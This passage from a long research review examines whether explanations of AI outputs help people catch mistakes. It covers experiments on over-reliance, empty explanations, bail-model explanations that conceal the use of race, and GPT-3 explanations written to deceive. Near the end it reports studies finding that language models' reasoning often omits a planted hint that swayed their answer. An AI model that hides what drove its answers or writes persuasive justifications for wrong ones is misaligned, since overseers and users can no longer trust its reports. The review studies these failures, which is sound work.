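The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the model's estimate, which was unreasonably high. People who saw the formula could have worked out what had gone wrong, but they corrected the estimate less than people who did not see it. The researchers found the same thing when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

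Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Two further experiments support this. When participants priced all the apartments before they saw the model, seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. Seeing the formula also did no significant harm when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't.

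A formula describes how a model works in general. Explanations of single outputs might direct people's attention better, and many studies had reported that they improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. In a task like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell which outputs are right.

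Bansal and colleagues therefore used questions on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the answer.

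On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanation A in the invented example has the same effect.

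Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people explanations for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

### The effort of checking

People may not have read the explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. They tried to make people think harder with cognitive forcing functions, interventions that interrupt quick judgments. One example is a checklist that a doctor must complete before making a diagnosis.

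In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI, which found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. Some participants saw all of this at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. On the meals where the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

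| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing functions, which make people slow down, reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Across all the meals, the forcing functions hardly changed the share of people who found the right ingredient, which was 57% with them and 56% without. People must therefore have done worse on the meals where the AI was right, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

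Buçinca and colleagues gave explanations to everyone who had help from the AI, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions. It does show that people's trust can be a poor guide to whether the AI is right. Participants who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong choice of ingredient, but not reliably more likely to follow its right one.

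Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different reason why explanations often fail. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they stand to lose by following it blindly. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

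Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a person loses 10 points for a wrong decision. If she follows the AI blindly, she loses 2 points on average. If solving the problem herself takes 8 points of effort, and so does checking the answer, she should follow the AI. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 1 point means she should check instead, provided she can spot the mistakes. If the problem is so easy that solving it takes only 1 point, she will do it herself, and the explanation changes nothing. If she loses 50 points for a wrong decision, following blindly loses her 10 on average, so she should solve the problem or check the answer even without an explanation.

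Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of the maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Having four exits makes over-reliance easier to measure, because a person who ignores the AI and guesses will match a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no task. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

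In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the highlighted path followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggestion. They also made more correct decisions, according to an exploratory analysis. In the smallest mazes, with ten squares on each side, the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and highlights are much easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader has to trace through the maze. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer.

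The account would be hard to test if researchers could judge the effort of checking only by whether people checked. One of the five studies avoided this problem by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

The highlighted path also differs from most explanations that researchers hope will earn trust, because it need not reflect how the program found the exit. If an unbroken path leads from the start to the exit, the exit is right, however the program found it. An explanation that people can check against the problem may therefore be more useful for catching a wrong output than an accurate account of the model's computation. But a doctor who wants to know whether the tool will work with next year's scanner still needs the accurate account.

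### Digit classifiers and trivia players

People sometimes need to choose between systems rather than judge single outputs. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine buying software that recognises handwritten digits. They showed 100 of them two classifiers with the same stated accuracy. For each classifier, a map showed every image in the data as a dot and marked whether the classifier was certain about it. Participants also saw some of the images.

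Participants put more trust in the classifier with fewer uncertain images, rating it 2.9 on average and the other 3.5 on a six-point scale where 1 was best. Their trust had some resolution, since the accuracy figures did not distinguish the two. But of the 85 people who said what they had based their judgment on, 36 relied on the number of uncertain images. This rule is risky because a classifier that is rarely uncertain may be overconfident. Another 29 considered whether the labels made sense for the individual images, for example whether a digit marked "uncertain" was badly written.

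The other 96 participants saw only accuracy figures, for a different pair of classifiers, and also trusted the better one more. They were about as satisfied with the figures as the first group was with the maps, and trusted them about as much. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the maps significantly more, but the difference (p = 0.070) is not significant at their threshold of 0.05. Nobody had to accept or reject any outputs, so the study can't show whether the maps would reduce over-reliance.

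Most of the evidence on single outputs comes from people with little knowledge of the task and little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people, and that in about half the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team then gave a final answer for points.

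The teams got 43% of the questions right at first and 82% after discussion, while a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. At least one of the two agents was right on only 78% of the questions, so the teams would have scored lower by copying an agent every time, even if they had always known which one to copy. They abandoned a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could have happened, and failed to adopt a right one in 3.9%. These players resisted bad advice far better than the people who judged meals, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

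When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one round, one agent agreed with the team with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team switched to the second agent's answer, which was right. One player explained that they trusted its "citation more". Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict this, because players with the question in front of them can check a cited clue in seconds but may have no way to check a general claim about history or music.

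Gor and colleagues warn, though, that their study was observational and can't establish causes. Agents that cited clues may also have been better at answering or had easier questions. When teams revised their answers, they went by agreement between the agents in 55% of cases, by their own knowledge in 35% and by an explanation in only 4%. Agreement could also mislead them, because when one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time.

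Players may also have treated citations as a sign of quality without checking them. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question in wording. The best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the top six predictors of both players' choices and right answers. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were well behind the best models by 2026. Better models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

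For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students, who also wanted citations they could check. But the students described relying on AI systems they did not trust, because they could use them at two in the morning without being judged. If people rely on a system because it is convenient, a better explanation may do little to change how often they use it, though it could still help them notice a mistake.

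### Results that do not fit

If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, an explanation helps when it makes checking an output easier than solving the task afresh. Their own data include an exception. In 25-by-25 mazes, people without explanations followed wrong suggestions more often than they did in the smallest mazes, so explanations had room to reduce this overreliance. The researchers predicted that the highlighted path would do so, but found no difference. The path may not have saved enough effort, but someone could say that after any disappointing result, so the claim needs separate evidence about effort in mazes of that size.

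The apartment experiments are harder to reconcile with the account. Once someone suspects that a three-bathroom apartment is overpriced, a formula that adds $350,000 for each bathroom makes the fault very easy to find. People who had the formula should have corrected the model more, but they corrected it less. Even with the red message describing what was odd about the apartment, they did no better than people without the formula. The formula may have made the model's arithmetic easy to check, but checking the price still required some knowledge of what apartments cost. Another possible explanation is that people must notice a problem before they weigh the effort of checking, and extra information can make them less likely to notice it.

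Effort doesn't explain the book review results either, since highlights should have been about as easy to check there as on the beer reviews. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. But people without highlights had the same chance to learn from those mistakes. Highlights on a sentence that the AI had plainly misread may have made its mistakes more obvious, though nobody tested this.

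The meals experiment suggests that people can also give up answers they have already worked out. One of the forcing functions made participants choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, these participants did not do significantly better than people who had to wait or click a button. If their first choices were about as good as those of people with no AI, many of them must have dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. They can't have done this to save effort, because they had already done the work, so they presumably thought the AI knew better.

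The content of an explanation therefore matters as well as effort, because checking an explanation helps only if a wrong output comes with one that looks wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues guaranteed this by sending the path through a wall. For the law school questions, however, Bansal and colleagues wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at about the same length as the arguments for right ones. A careful reader would have found a reasonable case for the wrong answer, so it isn't surprising that people accepted more wrong answers.

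The review by Raees and Papangelis lists explanations based on features or examples as having no effect on appropriate reliance. It lists deductive explanations, which argue from a general rule to the case at hand, as helpful, but only one study in the review tested them. A reader can check a deduction step by step, whereas a list of feature weights gives her little to check except whether the features are present.

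An explanation that makes one check easier can also lead people to skip a better one. Participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment were less likely to open all the source documents when an explanation summarised them. This saved time, but they would have been less likely to find any important sentence the summary had left out.

Some outputs are hard to check whatever the explanation. A maze contains everything a person needs to confirm the exit, and a trivia question contains at least some clues. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend, however, concerns the future. An explanation can help a judge check inputs such as the number of past offences, but she can't use it to confirm the prediction itself.

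## Explanations that win trust a system has not earned

People who cannot check an output themselves may judge it by its explanation. They can then trust the system too much if the explanation contains no information, misdescribes the system, or makes a convincing case for a wrong answer.

### Empty explanations

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues ran an experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people about to use the machine. Of those asked, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

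*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw real ones about calories, nutrition and how certain the app was. Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 who saw empty explanations and all 10 who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

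The groups were too small for statistical tests. The empty explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to wording that merely sounded like a reason.

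A larger experiment gives less support to the idea that any explanation will reassure people. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised deciding when imaginary Americans should start drawing their state pensions, and saw the best age after each decision. A third of them also read a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". In a test without help, people were wrong by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 years after empty ones and 2.9 years after none.

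People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty, so their satisfaction ratings would not have shown which explanations had taught them anything. But people who read empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people who read none. That comparison is weak evidence about trust, since people were rating how well the practice had prepared them for the test. The earlier experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review had conflicting results. One found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier, while another found that they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

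### Explanations that misdescribe the system

A detailed explanation can mislead people more than an empty one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students what a model should consider when it predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. They showed 41 students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

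| What the students saw | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that mentioned none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that mentioned jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each explanation reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. When giving their reasons, most students mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

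The students wrongly trusted the model not to use race or gender. In Jacovi et al.'s sense, this is a different contract from accuracy. The students were not necessarily wrong about accuracy, since the model was right about 83% of defendants. Gilpin and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they condemned explanations that hide a system's undesirable attributes.

Misleading explanations don't always win trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues gave people classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of them. Unfaithful explanations lowered trust in the 76% classifier, while faithful ones made no significant difference. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song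 Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) had the opposite result. Its 162 participants used an unreliable system for a task in which it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. The difficulty of judging the answers may account for the different result. People soon notice when a classifier is nearly always wrong, and most have their own opinion of a pop song, but they have less basis for doubting an explanation when they can't judge the answer.

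### Disagreement between methods

Developers can also mislead themselves and their users by accident, because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen this. One had seen one method count an applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for refusing a loan and another count it as a reason against refusing. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

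Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest is

feature agreement = features in both top-k lists / k

If two methods each list the five most important features of a loan application and have three in common, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only features in the same position on both lists. If only one of the three shared features has the same position on both, the rank agreement is 1/5, or 0.2.

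The researchers compared six explanation methods, including LIME. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which means that, on average, a pair gave the same rank to about one of the 11 words or fewer. On images, two of the methods agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95, while some others hardly agreed.

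Two methods can give different explanations of the same output without either being wrong, because they define importance differently. LIME, for example, reports the weights of a simple model fitted near the case, while another method divides the predicted probability among the features. But a doctor or loan officer who sees one list of important features will probably take it as the reason for the output, without knowing that another method would have given her a different list.

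People who choose an explanation method also have little to guide them. Of 14 practitioners who had seen explanations conflict at work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, such as choosing the most recent method or the easiest to implement. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one were that it matched their intuition better.

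### Faithfulness and prior belief

Choosing explanations by intuition is risky because it favours those that match what experts already believe, as Herman had warned. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by asking 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a score from 0 to 1 for its faithfulness. The researchers invented the explanations so that they could pair very high or very low scores with either sensible or irrelevant highlights. Participants answered on a scale from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "recommend".

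One task was to distinguish two lung conditions on X-rays. When the faithfulness score was high, the doctors rated models with sensible highlights 1.81 points higher than models with irrelevant ones. That is reasonable, because a faithful explanation that highlights the wrong part of the chest is a good reason to reject a model. When the score was very low, the highlights revealed almost nothing about the model, but sensible ones still raised the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points. One doctor wrote that seeing the right regions highlighted mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

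Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. The students knew little about X-rays, and a high faithfulness score raised their ratings by 0.32 points when the highlights were sensible and 0.09 when they were irrelevant. Neither increase was significant. The doctors served as the laypeople in a task about butterflies, where a high score raised their ratings by 0.45 and 0.80 points, and only the larger increase was significant. Laypeople could also use faithfulness only because the researchers printed a score beside each image.

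### Persuasive explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for either side of a question. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, with half the labels wrong, and participants could revise their ratings. About half the participants also saw a reason for each label, written by GPT-3, an early language model.

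Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so the labels had a larger effect than the explanations. This fits the results of *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), a study that asked 300 people about health claims. Just telling people that the AI had labelled a claim true or false moved more than half of them towards that label, although half the labels were wrong.

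Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. The rating scale could account for some of the difference. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

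People believed false headlines less when a false explanation did not logically support the label, even if its statements sounded plausible. For example, a broadcaster's support for a politician doesn't show that the broadcaster plans to expand. People who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), included a second group that rated trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants. In one example, the paper treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other trivia items had similar errors, the trivia results would be hard to interpret. The estimates above are for headlines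 only.

### False trust in answers to exam questions

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati chose a task that most participants could follow but not solve. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people.

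One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's full written reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth group saw a case for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, and the last group saw a case for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

This differs from over-reliance, which divides by all the wrong answers. The results were:

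| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

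By Palod and colleagues' own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, although they write that the reasoning and the one-sided case increased it. The one-sided case raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it also led people to accept many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the study's description of it as persuasive but uninformative is misleading.

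Of the explanations, the case for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 54.2% to 46.9%. However, each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to about seven answers and could easily be due to chance. The rates of false trust also depend on how often the AI is right. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, false trust would have been about 9% with no explanation and 7% with the case for and against.

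Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives their accuracy, with false trust in brackets:

| What people saw with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
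| Case for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Case for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did best without an explanation, but there were few of them, so the figures in that column are especially uncertain. People with partial knowledge did best with both sides, which raised their accuracy by almost 17 points compared with the answer alone. People who could not solve the problem did best with the full reasoning.

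It makes sense that an argument against the answer would help people with partial knowledge most. Suppose a model is asked to find the speed of a block at the bottom of a rough slope, and its solution ignores friction. A student who half remembers her physics may find the solution convincing. If she reads in the argument against it that the slope is rough, she can see that this matters, even though she could not have solved the problem or found the mistake herself. A student who has never studied physics can't decide between the two arguments, and one who can solve the problem doesn't need them.

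On this view, a user can see from the objection which step to check, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of why explanations help. Palod and colleagues did not test this directly. But seeing a case against a right answer can also lead people to reject it. People accepted fewer right answers when they saw both sides than when they saw only the case in favour.

The participants were poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the case for the answer as helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it without solving the problem. They rated the full reasoning that the AI had produced while reaching its answer lowest, at 56.5%.

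### What models leave out of their reasoning

Even the full reasoning may omit what determined the answer. In Young's experiment with planted hints, the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them, averaged over all 12 models. The rates depend partly on the grading method. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged hints 81.0% of the time under one method and 71.9% under another.

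Many users never see the full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) therefore compared models' reasoning with their final answers, in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the result:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
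| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The answers alone revealed the hint in about a third of cases. The reasoning revealed it much more often, but the study measured this by searching for keywords that referred to the hint. A model can mention a hint without disclosing that it followed it, so the figures may overstate how often the reasoning revealed the hint's influence.

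### What a test of faithfulness can show

Defenders of explanation can reply that these failures come from bad explanations. Few people would recommend empty reasons or a list of features that conceals the use of race. On this view, developers should test explanations for faithfulness and show users only those that pass.

This would rule out some of the worst cases, but much depends on the test. A common test is how often the explanation predicts the model's output, and the misleading explanations of the bail model did very well on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every output and still mislead. In a town where everyone of one race lives north of the river and everyone else lives south of it, a model that uses race and an explanation that refers only to addresses would agree about every resident. A tester who can run the model on altered cases could change a defendant's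 race but not the address, and would see the output change even though the explanation predicts it won't.

A user who sees only the explanation can't do this. She also can't run the experiment that follows from Jacovi et al.'s definition of warranted trust, in which researchers change the model and see whether trust changes too. Krishna and colleagues point out that even specialists often can't apply the existing tests. Some tests require retraining the model without certain features, and the people who need the explanation may not have access to the model.

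The user could instead rely on a published test result, which would be somewhat informative for language models. Suppose a hint influences 10 answers in 100, and the model's reasoning mentions it in seven of those 10. Of the 93 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention a hint, three were influenced by one. So if she sees no mention of a hint in the reasoning, the risk that one influenced the answer falls from 10% to about 3%. If she sees only the final answers, and they mention the hint in a third of the influenced cases, the risk falls only to about 7%.

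But those rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the hint and knew what to look for. With an ordinary question, nobody knows what else may have influenced the answer, or whether the model would disclose it as often. The user also can't tell from a good average whether the explanation she is reading is unfaithful. Even when people have a faithfulness score for the individual explanation, they may give it little weight, as the doctors in Han and colleagues' study did.

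An explanation can also pass the test when the answer is wrong. If a model ignores friction and its explanation includes this fact, only a user who knows that friction matters can spot the mistake from the explanation.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users question the system instead of giving them a single explanation. The researchers let six more students explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and these students already knew that race was worth asking about.
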